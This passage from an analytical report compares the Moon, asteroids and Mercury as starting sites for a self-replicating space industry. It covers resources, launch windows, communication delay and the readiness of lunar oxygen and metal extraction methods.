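Metzger and colleagues think ice solves this problem. The permanently dark craters near the poles hold frozen carbon and nitrogen compounds as well as water, so they conclude that the Moon has every element industry needs. Pascal Lee, a planetary scientist at the SETI Institute, is much less optimistic about the ice. Foust (2026), in *Is the south pole the right place for a lunar base?*, reports that Lee puts the south pole's water at about 600 million tonnes and the water content of even the wettest soil at only 0.5%. If the ice held a tenth as much carbon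 as water, a tonne of that soil would yield half a kilogram of carbon, just five times as much as dry soil. Robots would also have to dig at 40 to 90 kelvin, which Lee says none can do yet.

A small industry could avoid the problem by importing its 100 tonnes of carbon in a single Starship. An industry at line C (20 terawatts) would have 2 billion tonnes of equipment and need 20 million tonnes of carbon. On the same assumption about the ice, that would be a third of the carbon in Lee's estimate. So the Moon probably has enough carbon for line C, but in very poor ore.

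The other drawbacks are dust and darkness. No wind or water has worn down the grains of lunar soil, so they are sharp and damage seals and bearings. To estimate the effect of the long nights, Metzger and colleagues compared an industry that could run 70% of the time, on a well-lit polar ridge, with one that could run 40% of the time, nearer the equator. The equatorial industry ended up less than a tenth the size. The gap is so large because each generation of machines builds the next, so running 1.75 times as long gives a 16-fold advantage after five generations.

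### Near-Earth asteroids

The forecaster who expected a full Dyson swarm to take 20 to 60 years considers metallic and stony asteroids the most plausible source of material. Lifting rock off a small asteroid takes almost no energy, and collectors floating beside it have no long nights. Some asteroids also contain carbon, which the Moon lacks. Samples from Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres across, are nearly 5% carbon, so about 2,100 tonnes of similar rock would contain the 100 tonnes of carbon in the example.

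The main objection to near-Earth asteroids is their size. Line C would take 27 asteroids the size of Bennu, even if every gram were usable. Eros is far bigger, but takes more propellant to reach than the most accessible asteroids. Each asteroid also follows its own orbit, so a plant that had used up one would have to travel to the next.

Near-weightlessness also makes asteroids harder to mine. A stone that leaves Bennu's surface at more than about 20 centimetres per second never comes back, so careless digging would surround the machine with debris. When NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft touched Bennu in 2020, its sampling arm sank about half a metre into loose rubble. *What can Space Resources do for Astronomy and Planetary Science?* (2016) counts the Moon's gravity as an advantage in both mining and refining. On the Moon, dust settles, ore stays in its hopper and molten metal separates from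 slag. An asteroid plant could spin to imitate gravity, but this would add mass and moving parts.

There is also little experience to draw on. Spacecraft have brought less than 130 grams of asteroid material back to Earth.

### Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg chose Mercury because it has plenty of metal and lies where they wanted to put the swarm. By their figures, Mercury is 70% metal and 30% silicate, but most of the metal is in the core. NASA's MESSENGER orbiter found a surface rich in magnesium and sulphur and poor in iron. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore expected more waste at first and suggested that the first collectors might have to use less iron. Magnesium or aluminium could replace iron in many parts, though nobody has tested a process on real Mercury soil.

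Getting to Mercury is the larger problem, because it has no atmosphere to slow a ship down and a lander has to do all its braking with engines. A direct flight with methane engines would need about 75 tonnes in low Earth orbit for every tonne landed, compared with five for the Moon. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates about four for the lunar poles. A Starship-sized delivery of 100 tonnes would take roughly 190 flights to Mercury, instead of 11 to the Moon. A 10,000-tonne seed would take nearly two years of launches at a million tonnes a year.

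Planetary flybys and efficient ion engines can save most of that propellant but lengthen the trip. The European-Japanese BepiColombo mission, launched in October 2018, used both. It needed nine flybys, as Emily B (2026) recounts in *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn*, and became the second spacecraft to orbit Mercury on 21 November 2026. A software fault cut its braking burn short, but the orbit is stable, and the two science orbiters should separate on 9 December, according to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*.

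Armstrong and Sandberg thought it plausible in 2013 that a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury. This would break no physical law, but no spacecraft has ever landed there intact, and the ground near the equator reaches about 430°C by day.

### What the extra sunlight is worth

Mercury gets 6.7 times as much sunlight as the Moon, but lifting a kilogram off it takes 3.2 times as much energy. By Armstrong and Sandberg's growth rule, if both sites used the same collectors and spent a tenth of their power on launching, a square kilometre of collectors near the Moon would launch enough material for about 65 more square kilometres a year, compared with 137 on Mercury.

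That comparison allows less energy for refining each kilogram of lunar material than the Mercury calculation does. If lunar refining takes as much energy per kilogram as the Mercury calculation allows, the lunar figure falls to about 22. The table shows both cases, with the same five-year lag and starting area of one working square kilometre.

| | Mercury | Moon, a tenth of power for launching | Moon, same refining energy per kilogram as Mercury |
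|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time once growth settles | 8 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| Years to line C | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| Years to line D (1% of the Sun's output) | 36 | 43 | 54 |

Mercury's lead at line C is only four to seven years, so a lunar plant that started seven years earlier would reach that line at the same time or sooner. The difficulty of delivering a seed to Mercury, and of designing machines for a surface where no spacecraft has landed, could easily delay a plant there by that long.

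At line D the lead grows to between 7 and 18 years. On the Moon, builders would also have to strip a layer more than four kilometres deep from the entire surface, even with very light collectors, at 80 grams per square metre. This assumes that half the rock is waste and that the swarm orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun. On Mercury the layer would be about 300 metres deep, because collectors closer to the Sun can be smaller. Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan (2021), in *Concentrated Lunar Resources*, suggest that people would object less to mines on the far side of the Moon, which cannot be seen from Earth, but mining on this scale would change the near side too.

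The near-Earth asteroids together contain less than 1% of the material needed for line D, but the main belt between Mars and Jupiter has enough. thequantummilkman asked how small a belt asteroid must be before a solar panel there could lift as much rock as the same panel on Mercury. The answer given, a hundredth of Mercury's radius, is too strict. Sunlight in the belt is about fifty times weaker, but lifting a kilogram off Ceres, the largest body there, takes about seventy times less energy, so a panel on any belt asteroid could lift at least as much rock as one on Mercury. But melting a kilogram of rock to refine it takes about as much energy in the belt as on Mercury, so Mercury keeps a large advantage if refining uses most of the power.

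The best first site therefore depends on the finish line. The Moon is the safest choice for line A, a first useful tonnage. *What can Space Resources do for Astronomy and Planetary Science?* judged in 2016 that commercial extraction there was plausible by 2035. The Moon is also the best choice for line B, where local plants make more than half the mass of new equipment, because carbon is a small part of that mass. It is slightly better for line C because it is much easier to reach. Mercury or the main belt is the best choice only for line D. Near-Earth asteroids aren't the best choice for any of the four lines, but they could supply a lunar industry with carbon and nitrogen.

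### Learning on the Moon, building elsewhere

A planner who wants line D might still begin on the Moon and move on later. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, lunar factories eventually build six spacecraft to carry 72 tonnes of equipment to the asteroid belt. Reaching Ceres takes a delta-v of 9.5 kilometres per second, so the fleet burns about 1,400 tonnes of hydrogen and oxygen. If the icy lunar soil is 0.5% water, making that propellant would take at least 280,000 tonnes of it. Digging up that much soil would be a large job for a first plant but a minor one for a large industry.

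Metzger and colleagues want to start on the Moon partly because the round-trip signal delay is about 2.5 seconds, so people on Earth can steer robots there until the robots can work alone. Transformative AI weakens this argument because it could run the robots from the start. A better reason is that replacement parts can arrive within days. If a bearing design fails on the Moon, engineers can try several more in the time it takes to send a single replacement to Mercury.

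Lessons from the Moon would carry over better to Mercury than to asteroids, because both have silicate soil, a vacuum and enough gravity to hold a digger down. A machine that relies on its own weight would have to be redesigned for an asteroid, although work on chips, solar cells and robot joints would still be useful.

Growing a bigger seed on the Moon is a weaker reason to go there first. Under the growth rule above, if a tenth of the power goes to launches, the Moon would take nearly eleven years to go from one square kilometre of collectors to 1,000. Starting on Mercury with 1,000 square kilometres instead of one would save only about seven years, so sending a small seed straight to Mercury would be quicker, if it worked. With enough rockets, the planner could land on the Moon first and send the Mercury seed as soon as the lunar plant had shown that its machines worked, without waiting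 for the plant to grow.

### Crowded ridges at the lunar poles

The Moon has plenty of ordinary rock but very few ideal places to start. Elvis and colleagues list the special sites, such as cold craters, iron deposits and good places for launchers, and usually find fewer than ten of each kind, each a few kilometres across. The scarcest are the "peaks of eternal light", polar ridges that are almost always in sunlight. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) puts their total area at about one square kilometre.

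At the Moon's south pole, each patch of ground that is sunlit more than 70% of the time covers only a few hundred square metres. Ten metres above the ground, an area of 200 by 500 metres is sunlit more than 90% of the time. But the Sun stays close to the horizon, so panels shade one another. When the Sun is 1.5 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre mast casts a shadow about 380 metres long.

A row of panels ten metres tall and 500 metres long would deliver at most about 2 megawatts, assuming 30% efficiency. If equipment needs 10 watts per kilogram, that would run 200 tonnes of it, far less than a 10,000-tonne seed. Elvis and colleagues think towers a kilometre high may be feasible in the Moon's weak gravity, and these could raise the power a hundredfold, but the industry would still outgrow the ridge long before reaching line C. The ridges would matter most for the first plant and its first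 few doublings, so competition for them would come early.

Competition for the best lunar sites may already have begun. Foust reports that NASA cites competition with China for a handful of good locations as a reason to go to the south pole. NASA has not yet announced the exact site of its base. China's Chang'e-7 will probably land close to Shackleton crater, according to Space Daily's *China built Chang'e‑7 to place a rover and hopping probe* (2026), and well-lit ridges lie only a few kilometres from that crater. China has postponed the mission until 2027 (Kovac, *China delays ambitious Chang'e 7 moon mission until 2027*, 2026). Astronomers also want space near the south pole. The *NASA Innovative Advanced Concepts Phase I Final Report* (2025) on a proposed lunar telescope assumes a site near Connecting Ridge, close to several early candidate sites for American landings.

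A single country or company could occupy all the peaks, and might not need to claim ownership to do so. In their 2016 paper, Elvis and colleagues imagine someone stringing a 100-metre wire along a ridge as a radio telescope. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate any part of the Moon, but it also requires visitors to take precautions against disrupting equipment. Any machine that came near would disturb the telescope, so the owner could argue that everyone else had to stay away.

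A rival shut out of the ridges could still build elsewhere, using solar panels that work 40% of the time. In Metzger and colleagues' comparison, its industry would end up less than a tenth the size of one on the ridges. It would be at least 3.3 doublings behind, or more than six and a half years if industry doubled every two years, unless it had a reactor or another source of power at night.

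## Travel times, launch windows and communication delay

A ship travelling between planets spends most of the trip coasting around the Sun. The route that uses the least fuel is half an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and the target's orbit at the other. The ship fires its engines at each end, and the Sun's gravity determines how long it coasts in between, which is about eight and a half months for a trip to Mars.

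Mars also has to be at the far end of the ellipse when the ship arrives. This alignment occurs every 26 months, when Earth laps Mars. A ship that leaves outside this launch window needs far more propellant.

| Site | One-way trip | Interval between windows | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2–5 days | About 10 days | 1.3 seconds |
| Near-Earth asteroid | 6 months to 4 years | Under 3 years for most, longer for many of the easiest | Under a minute to about 20 minutes |
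| Mars | 6–9 months | 26 months | 3–22 minutes |
| Mercury, direct | 3.5 months | 4 months | 4–12 minutes |
| Mercury, with flybys and ion engines | 8 years | Irregular, because Venus must line up too | 4–12 minutes |
| Asteroid belt (Ceres) | 15–16 months | 15 months | 13–33 minutes |

The ten-day interval between launches to the Moon is Musk's figure, which *A city on the moon* quotes along with a two-day trip time. The interval probably reflects refuelling, because a ship waiting in a fixed orbit for its tankers lines up with the Moon only every week or two.

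The more closely a near-Earth asteroid's orbit resembles Earth's, the less propellant the trip takes, but the less often the two line up. Galache, Beeson and colleagues (2015) found in *The Need for Speed in Near-Earth Asteroid Characterization* that about 80% of known near-Earth asteroids line up with Earth at intervals of less than three years. But an asteroid only 10% further from the Sun than Earth lines up every seven and a half years. Wertz (2004), in *Rapid Interplanetary Round Trips at Moderate Energy*, puts the lowest-energy round trip to such an asteroid at eight years, with about 13 months spent flying and the rest waiting for the return window.

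A mission that could go to any asteroid has much more choice. NASA has identified over 4,700 that astronauts could visit, and one example round trip takes 152 days, according to New Space Economy's *Prospects for Future Human Space Flight Missions to Near-Earth Asteroids* (2023). But *Low-Energy Round-Trip Trajectories to Near-Earth Objects using Low Thrust* (2026) shows that the set of reachable asteroids changes from one departure period to the next. These changes matter less to a prospector than to a factory, which needs repeated deliveries to the same place. For the asteroid 2000 FJ10, whose orbit is nearly in step with Earth's, good launch windows come about three years apart (*Physical and dynamical characterisation of low Delta-V NEA (190491) 2000 FJ10*, 2012).

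### Three missions and their dates

OSIRIS-REx left Earth on 8 September 2016 and reached Bennu on 3 December 2018, after nearly 27 months. It started home on 10 May 2021 and dropped off its sample on 24 September 2023, according to NASA's *Press Kit* (2023). Japan's Hayabusa2 launched on 3 December 2014, took almost 43 months to reach the asteroid Ryugu, stayed for 16 months and took another 13 to return (NASA's *Hayabusa2*). The round trip lasted seven years for OSIRIS-REx and six for Hayabusa2, and each spent about 4.6 years of that travelling.

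OSIRIS-REx then set off for a second asteroid, Apophis, which it should reach in 2029 after a trip of nearly six years. The spacecraft weighed about 1.2 tonnes when it set off, and a mining plant that had used up its first asteroid would be much harder to move.

Mariner 10 reached Mercury in 147 days in the 1970s, but it only flew past. A spacecraft gains speed as it falls towards the Sun, and ESA's *Why does it take so long to get to Mercury* explains that it has to lose much of that speed before Mercury's weak gravity can capture it. BepiColombo slowed down with one flyby of Earth, two of Venus and six of Mercury, plus long periods of braking with ion engines.

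The University of Leicester's *BepiColombo* gives a planned travel time to Mercury of seven years from the 2018 launch, but a fault that limited power to the ion engines extended the trip to eight. Gough (2026), in *After More Than 8 Years and Nine Flybys, Bepi-Colombo is Orbiting Mercury*, reports that science operations should begin in April 2027. The low-propellant route to Mercury therefore takes longer than some estimates for the whole industrial build-up on Earth.

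### The price of a faster trip

Chemical rockets can shorten a trip by burning more propellant. The round trip to Mars that uses the least propellant takes about 2.7 years, nearly half of it spent at Mars waiting for a launch window home. Wertz finds that a trip of 14 to 15 months takes a delta-v of about 14 kilometres per second. A ship with methane engines would need a starting mass of about 44 tonnes for every tonne that finishes the trip. A five-month round trip needs at least five times the delta-v of the 2.7-year trip, which is not practical with methane engines.

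Machinery needs no food or air on the way and doesn't have to come back, so there is less reason to hurry than with a crew. If a faster route takes twice the launch mass per tonne delivered, the same rockets deliver half the seed, and the industry needs one extra doubling to reach the same size. The faster route is worth taking only if it saves more than one doubling time. For an industry that doubles every two years, doubling the launch mass to shorten an eight-month flight to Mars isn't worthwhile, because it would save less than eight months.

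For Mercury, by contrast, the direct flight could be the better choice if enough rockets were available. Suppose the slow route took 10 tonnes in low orbit per tonne landed, instead of the 75 for a direct flight. With the same mass in orbit, the slow route could land a seed 7.5 times as large, which is worth 2.9 doublings, or just under six years of growth. But the direct flight arrives nearly eight years sooner, which more than makes up for its smaller seed.

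Ion engines use much less propellant than chemical rockets, but faster trips require more electrical power. Landau and Strange, in *Near Earth Asteroid Accessible to Human Exploration*, found that solar arrays about as powerful as the International Space Station's, which produce up to 260 kilowatts, would allow several asteroid missions of 1 to 1.5 years. These missions would start with a half to a third of the mass that chemical rockets need.

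Changing the speed of a loaded 250-tonne cargo ship (a Starship hull with 100 tonnes of cargo) by 10 kilometres per second in a year would take about 2.4 megawatts, or nine times the station's supply. This assumes an exhaust speed of 30 kilometres per second and engines that are 60% efficient. Doing it in six months would take twice the power. Solar panels also produce less power farther from the Sun. ESA planned to run only one of BepiColombo's four ion engines at a time until the craft was inside Venus's orbit, because the panels couldn't power a second (ESA's *BepiColombo Interplanetary Cruise Phase* (2007)). At Ceres the same panels would deliver about an eighth as much power as they do near Earth.

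### How a delay slows growth

A trip made once adds its length to the total time, while a trip that every new machine has to make is part of the lag and so affects the growth rate.

Suppose each unit of industry makes g new units a year, and each new unit takes L years to start working. The units that start working today come from the industry that existed L years ago. If industry grows at a steady rate r, it was then smaller by a factor of e^(−rL), so

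r = g × e^(−rL)

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ r

Because r appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. In the Mercury calculation, g is about 137 a year and the lag is five years. A growth rate of 0.99 a year fits, because at that rate the industry would have been about 139 times smaller five years earlier, and 137 ÷ 139 is 0.99. That gives the eight-month doubling time mentioned earlier. With a six-month lag, which still leaves two of Mercury's 88-day years to put a collector in place, r rises to 6.2 a year and the doubling time falls to about six weeks.

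With the original five-year lag, the last rock leaves Mercury after about 36 years, as calculated earlier, and the last collectors start working five years later. The swarm therefore takes about 41 years to finish, while Armstrong and Sandberg give 31 years for taking the planet apart.

An early off-world industry would be far less productive than those collectors. Suppose one would double every 12 months, with a lag of three months, if it made all its own parts. If it instead can't finish any machine without a part from Earth, and orders the part when it starts building, the delay slows its growth. At Mars the part arrives after 21 months on average, including the wait for a launch window, so the doubling time rises to 22 months and ten doublings take 18 years instead of ten. For an asteroid with windows three years apart and a two-year trip, the doubling time is 29 months. On the Moon,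 where a part might take two weeks to arrive, it is 12.3 months.

These figures are a worst case, because steady growth is easy to forecast and planners could ship parts before the factories need them. At Mars, each shipment would have to cover the next 26 months of growth, so it would be about four and a half times as large as the one before. Most of the ships and launch pads would be busy for only a few weeks every two years. Forecasting growth also wouldn't help when a part breaks unexpectedly or its design turns out to be wrong.

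### Steering machines from Earth

Steering a digger on the Moon from Earth is slow but workable, since an operator can look and respond over 30,000 times a day. At Mars, where a radio signal's round trip averages about 25 minutes, the operator could do so fewer than 60 times a day, and at Ceres about 30. A digger whose bucket catches on a buried rock needs a response within a second or so, which rules out direct remote control from Earth beyond the Moon's neighbourhood, except at an asteroid during a very close pass.

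BepiColombo's arrival at Mercury shows why a spacecraft must be able to respond to faults without help from Earth. According to ESA, its braking burn ended early during a planned loss of contact, and the craft had already switched to safe mode when the signal returned. Mercury was 152 million kilometres from Earth, according to Inquisitr's *BepiColombo becomes second mission to orbit Mercury* (2026). A signal takes 8.5 minutes to travel that far, so even with unbroken contact, a command responding to the fault would have taken at least 17 minutes to reach the craft after the fault occurred.

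Safe mode works for a probe that can wait for instructions, but a smelter full of cooling metal is harder to pause, and a factory with thousands of machines would have something going wrong most of the time. Communication delay was therefore a serious objection to industry beyond the Moon when the only skilled operators were people on Earth. Transformative AI removes most of that objection, because the operator can run on computers at the site. Messages to Earth would then carry production reports, new designs and hard questions that can wait an hour for an answer.

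On-site AI needs chips and electricity, and early plants would have to import the chips. Supervisors on Earth would still face the communication delay. They would see a machine at Ceres do something dangerous up to 33 minutes after it happened, and an order to stop would take just as long to arrive.

### Test cycles in ten years

Radio also lets engineers study a test machine's results within an hour, so the machine doesn't have to return to Earth, but the hardware for the next test still has to travel out. The table assumes that each test takes a month on site, that redesigning and rebuilding takes another month, and that the first ship leaves on day one. It counts only tests whose designers have seen the previous test's results.

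| Site | Time between launches | Tests finished in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 10 weeks | About 50 |
| Mercury, direct | 8 months | 16 |
| Near-Earth asteroids, a different one each time, one-year trips | 14 months | 8 |
| Mars | 26 months | 5 |
| Ceres | 31 months | 4 |
| One near-Earth asteroid, windows every 3 years, one-year trips | 3 years | 3 |
| Mercury, by BepiColombo's route | Over 8 years | 1 |

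The eight tests on different asteroids are less useful than they seem, because a drill that works on solid metal may be useless in loose rubble. The 16 direct flights to Mercury would use a lot of propellant, and Mercury's tilted, oval orbit would make some launch windows worse than others.

Because of launch windows, a slightly faster trip can matter a lot or not at all. For Ceres, the trip that uses the least fuel is slightly too long for engineers to use the results in time for the next window, so they miss it. Shortening the trip by about two months would let them use that window and raise the count from four to seven. A faster ship would not change the count for Mars, because the results already arrive well before the next window. Launch windows also limit the benefit of faster design. If AI cut redesigning and rebuilding to a week, the Moon's count would rise to about 90, but the counts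 for Mars, Ceres and Mercury would not change.

Musk gave this as a reason for putting the Moon before Mars, writing that "we can iterate much faster". The Space Review pointed out that this had always been true, so it hardly explains why SpaceX changed its mind in 2026. It is still a good argument. In the earlier development example, simulation and parallel prototypes left six rounds of testing, which would take about 13 months on the Moon, three and a half years at Mercury by direct flight and more than 11 years at Mars.

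Engineers could make up for some of the lost rounds by sending twenty designs in each launch window and keeping the best. They could also do most of the testing on the Moon first. Machine tools at the site would save the most time, because a new design can reach Mars by radio in 22 minutes at most. A plant that could make its own bearings could try a better one without waiting for a ship, and only the parts it couldn't make would have to wait for a window.

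## Readiness of mining and refining on the Moon and asteroids

Nobody has yet extracted metal from the ground beyond Earth, which a plant would have to do before it could make its own bearings. Past missions brought back only samples, including about 5 grams from the asteroid Ryugu and 120 grams from Bennu. The only useful product anyone has made from local material on another world is oxygen. MOXIE, a small instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, made roughly 120 grams of it between 2021 and 2023 from Martian air, which required no digging, sorting or melting.

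Almost all other work has been done in laboratories on Earth. On the nine-level readiness scale, level 4 means the main parts work together in a laboratory, level 6 means a prototype works in conditions like those at the destination, and level 7 means a prototype works in space. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev 2026) applies a level only to a particular machine in a particular environment. An electric furnace is at level 9 in a steelworks but perhaps at level 3 on the Moon, because nobody has tested how molten metal and slag separate in a sixth of Earth's gravity.

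### Finding and digging the ore

A lunar plant that uses ice needs a lot of prospecting, whereas one that uses ordinary soil needs little because the Apollo samples show what the soil contains. The search for ice has gone badly. In February 2025 one rocket launched an orbiter and a lander that were meant to help find it. The orbiter, NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, soon failed, which Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure* attributes partly to a mistake in pointing its solar panels. The lander, IM-2, carried a drill that could reach a metre down, but it tipped over and never drilled into the soil.

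NASA has since offered Blue Origin up to $190 million to deliver VIPER, a 450-kilogram rover that will look for ice in dark craters. It was due to land in late 2027, but Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on its only launch pad in May 2026. Moon Monday's *What does Blue Origin’s New Glenn rocket explosion mean for NASA’s Artemis* puts delivery no earlier than the second half of 2028. A nuclear-powered rover called PROMISE should launch in late 2028 and spend 18 months drilling about a metre into the ground, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026). China may reach the dark craters first with Chang'e-7, now due in 2027. Xinhua reports that the mission combines an orbiter, a lander and a rover with a probe that can hop into permanently dark craters.

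Leger, Ghaffari-Tabrizi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling energy requirements for oxygen production on the Moon*, calculate that digging accounts for only about 0.01% of the energy needed to make oxygen from dry lunar soil. Digging is still difficult because a digger on the Moon has only a sixth of its Earth weight to push with, and sharp dust gets into its joints.

PlanetVac, a sampler that flew on the Blue Ghost 1 lander in 2025, avoids both problems by using gas pressure to lift the soil. ASCE's *Mining technologies dig up resources for life on the moon* (2026) notes that it hardly presses on the surface and has no exposed moving parts for dust to clog. But PlanetVac only collects samples, and a mine that used gas to move thousands of tonnes of soil would have to recover most of the gas. The American company Interlune is developing much larger excavators to mine the soil for helium-3,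 a rare gas, but has tested them only on Earth.

### Sorting

Some refining methods work on only one mineral, so a plant saves energy by separating that mineral first. Leger and colleagues model a plant that refines ilmenite, an oxide of iron and titanium that makes up about 10% of the soil in favourable places. The plant electrically charges the grains and uses charged plates to pull the ilmenite away from the rest.

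The quality of this sorting is the most important of the model's 22 inputs. Producing a kilogram of oxygen takes 53 kilowatt-hours if sorting raises the concentration of ilmenite only one and a half times, but a little over 20 if the ilmenite comes out nearly pure. But the evidence on how sorting works in low gravity comes from aircraft flying in arcs, which provide about 20 seconds of low gravity at a time.

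The model assumes that even decent sorting loses about half the ilmenite and that just over half of what remains never reacts. Producing one tonne of oxygen therefore takes about 400 tonnes of soil.

### Getting the oxygen out

Ice is in principle the simplest source of oxygen. A machine warms the frozen soil in a closed chamber, and the vapour condenses on a cold surface. The plant then purifies the water and splits it with an electric current. Turyshev estimates that the heating takes 3.2 to 9.9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. With Leger and colleagues' figures for splitting the water and for chilling and storing the oxygen, the total is 15 to 22 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen. Leger and colleagues also cite an earlier plant design that needs only 11.3.

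The amount of soil a plant must dig depends on how much ice the soil contains. If the wettest soil is only 0.5% water, as Lee estimates, producing one tonne of oxygen takes at least 225 tonnes of soil, more than half as much as the ilmenite plant needs. Low gravity makes splitting water less efficient, because bubbles cling to the electrodes for longer. *Predicting the efficiency of oxygen-evolving electrolysis on the Moon and Mars* reports about 11% less oxygen at lunar gravity than on Earth. A plant could make up for that with slightly larger equipment.

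Hydrogen reduction, the method in the ilmenite model, needs no ice. The reactor heats ilmenite to about 900°C in hydrogen, which removes oxygen bound to the iron, forming steam. The plant condenses the steam, splits the water, keeps the oxygen and reuses the hydrogen. Leger and colleagues estimate that producing liquid oxygen this way takes 24.3 ± 5.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. The reactor uses 55% of that energy, much of it to heat minerals that contribute no oxygen.

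Each tonne of oxygen also leaves about 3.5 tonnes of iron, mixed with titanium dioxide and unreacted grains. But yields are low. *Physicochemical properties of lunar regolith simulant for in situ oxygen production* (2026) reports a yield of 1.1% of the material's weight in a laboratory test, and earlier work reached 1 to 2%. The best ilmenite lies near the equator, so a plant there would have to be designed for two-week nights.

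Carbothermal reduction gets far more oxygen from each tonne of soil because it breaks down the silicates that make up most of the Moon's surface. Methane decomposes on molten soil, and its carbon combines with oxygen from the soil to form carbon monoxide. The plant then reacts the carbon monoxide with hydrogen to make methane, which it reuses, and water, which it splits to get the oxygen. *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024) reports that the American company ORBITEC extracted up to 28% of the soil's weight as oxygen. At that yield, a tonne of oxygen would take less than four tonnes of soil. ORBITEC heated the soil with lasers and focused sunlight, in a module that could make about a tonne of oxygen a year.

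The process uses carbon, which is scarce on the Moon, but in those experiments it lost at most 1.7 kilograms of carbon per tonne of oxygen. At that rate, a plant making 1,000 tonnes of oxygen a year would lose at most 1.7 tonnes of carbon, which one small delivery a year could replace.

Molten regolith electrolysis needs no hydrogen or carbon to process regolith, the loose soil and rubble on the Moon's surface. Heaters melt the soil, and then an electric current keeps the melt hot and splits its oxides. Oxygen bubbles off at one electrode and metal collects at the other. In some designs, a crust of unmelted soil lines the reactor and protects its walls from the corrosive melt.

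In late 2024 NASA's Kennedy Space Center and the company Lunar Resources ran the largest test so far. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production* (Toro Medina, Meier and colleagues, 2026) describes a reactor that held 25 kilograms of imitation lunar soil. The reactor ran in a vacuum chamber for nine hours and made 0.07 kilograms of oxygen an hour.

That comes to about 0.6 kilograms of oxygen, a small part of what the simulant contained. The process used 100 to 135 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, at least four times the modelled figure for hydrogen reduction. A larger reactor should use less energy per kilogram because it loses less heat for its size. But Toro Medina and colleagues still list soil feeding, waste removal, gas cleaning and a reusable reactor as future work, and these are most of what an experiment needs to become a plant.

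### Metal and solar cells

A self-replicating industry would need metal more than oxygen. Molten electrolysis produces both, but the plant has to separate the metal from a mixture of iron, silicon and other elements. Another method places solid oxides in molten calcium chloride at about 900°C and draws the oxygen out through the salt. According to *Critical Electrochemistry Technologies Applicable in Space Exploration*, this method can reduce every metal oxide in lunar soil. One team tried it on a simulant of the soil that China's Chang'e-5 mission brought back, and used a second cell to recover the carbon consumed in the first. The salt would have to come from Earth at first, so the plant would need to lose very little of it.

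Methods for making metal on Earth don't transfer easily to space. *Autonomous Robot Swarms for Off-World Construction and Resource Mining* (2019) reports that making a kilogram of low-grade steel takes 25 megajoules of energy (about 7 kilowatt-hours) and 23 litres of water, while a kilogram of aluminium takes 138 megajoules (about 38 kilowatt-hours) and 200 litres. A lunar smelter would have to recycle nearly all of that water or work without it.

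Blue Origin's Blue Alchemist project has gone furthest in turning soil into a finished product. Its reactor extracts iron, silicon and glass by molten electrolysis, and SatNews' *Blue Origin's major milestone toward permanent + sustainable lunar infrastructure* (2025) shows a working solar cell made from simulated lunar soil. In September 2025 the project passed its critical design review, which confirms that a design is detailed enough to build and test. Stamenkovic, an engineer at the company, told Aerospace America that it planned to make a solar cell from simulated soil in large vacuum chambers in 2026, with the whole process running autonomously.

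Success would put Blue Alchemist at only about level 5 or 6, because the chambers have Earth's gravity and the soil is artificial. One working cell would also be weak evidence of how many cells in a thousand would work. Solar cells need silicon with impurities measured in parts per million, and a plant that processes a different patch of ground each week has to reach that purity every time. Moon Monday's *Blue origin to hunt for a lunar oasis* predicts that NASA will keep bringing its lunar power equipment from Earth for at least a decade.

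In April 2026 Blue Origin also announced Air Pioneer, an oxygen reactor and purifier from the same project. It needs about a megawatt of power, according to heise online's *Blue Origin extracts oxygen from regolith*. A continuous megawatt would produce about 200 kilograms of oxygen a day at the efficiency of NASA's test, or a tonne a day at the efficiency Leger and colleagues calculate for hydrogen reduction.

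Researchers have given less attention to shaping the metal. Casting, rolling and printing work on Earth, but in a vacuum, hot metal cools only by radiation and by contact with other objects, and clean metal surfaces can stick together. China's planned Chang'e-8 mission should test making building material from lunar soil. Bricks are a sensible start because they don't need pure ingredients.

### Asteroids

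The refining methods for asteroids depend on the type of rock. Magnets could lift metal grains out of crushed stone. Heat could drive water out of carbon-rich rock, with a bag around the rock to catch the vapour. Carbon monoxide could extract iron and nickel by reacting with them under the right conditions to form gases, which deposit pure metal when heated further. Refiners on Earth have used this process on nickel for more than a century. At an asteroid, it would also let refiners move metal through pipes without relying on gravity.

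None of these methods has worked in space yet. AstroForge, a company that wants to mine platinum-group metals, put a small refinery in orbit in 2023 but couldn't switch it on (Wall, *Hope is all but lost for private asteroid probe in deep space*). Its next craft, Odin, flew on the same rocket as IM-2 and Lunar Trailblazer and was meant to check whether a particular asteroid was metallic. The team made contact several times before losing the probe for good (Snowden, *Odin't*).

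AstroForge's Odin spacecraft cost only $3.5 million, according to The Space Review, so the company can afford to fail more than once. It plans to send a 200-kilogram successor, Vestri, with the IM-3 lunar mission, now due in early 2027. Vestri will try to land on an asteroid and measure its metals. Another start-up, Karman+, hopes to launch its first asteroid mission as soon as 2027. Neither flight would produce metal in quantity, and if an asteroid turns out to have the wrong composition, the company has to start again with another one.

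### From half a kilogram to thousands of tonnes

The readiness levels in this table are rough estimates for use at the destination, based on the tests so far.

| Method | Readiness | Kilowatt-hours per kg of oxygen | Test record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and capturing ice | 4 | 11–22, calculated | Artificial icy soil on Earth, no lunar ice |
| Sorting by electric charge | 4 | 0.13, calculated | Seconds of low gravity on aircraft |
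| Hydrogen reduction | 4–5 | 24, calculated | Small batches on Earth |
| Carbothermal reduction | 5 | 18–35, early estimate for dry-soil methods | Module able to make about a tonne a year, on Earth |
| Molten regolith electrolysis | 5 | 100–135, measured | 25 kg of simulant in vacuum, Earth gravity |
| Solar cells from soil | 4 | Not an oxygen process | Working prototype cell from simulant |
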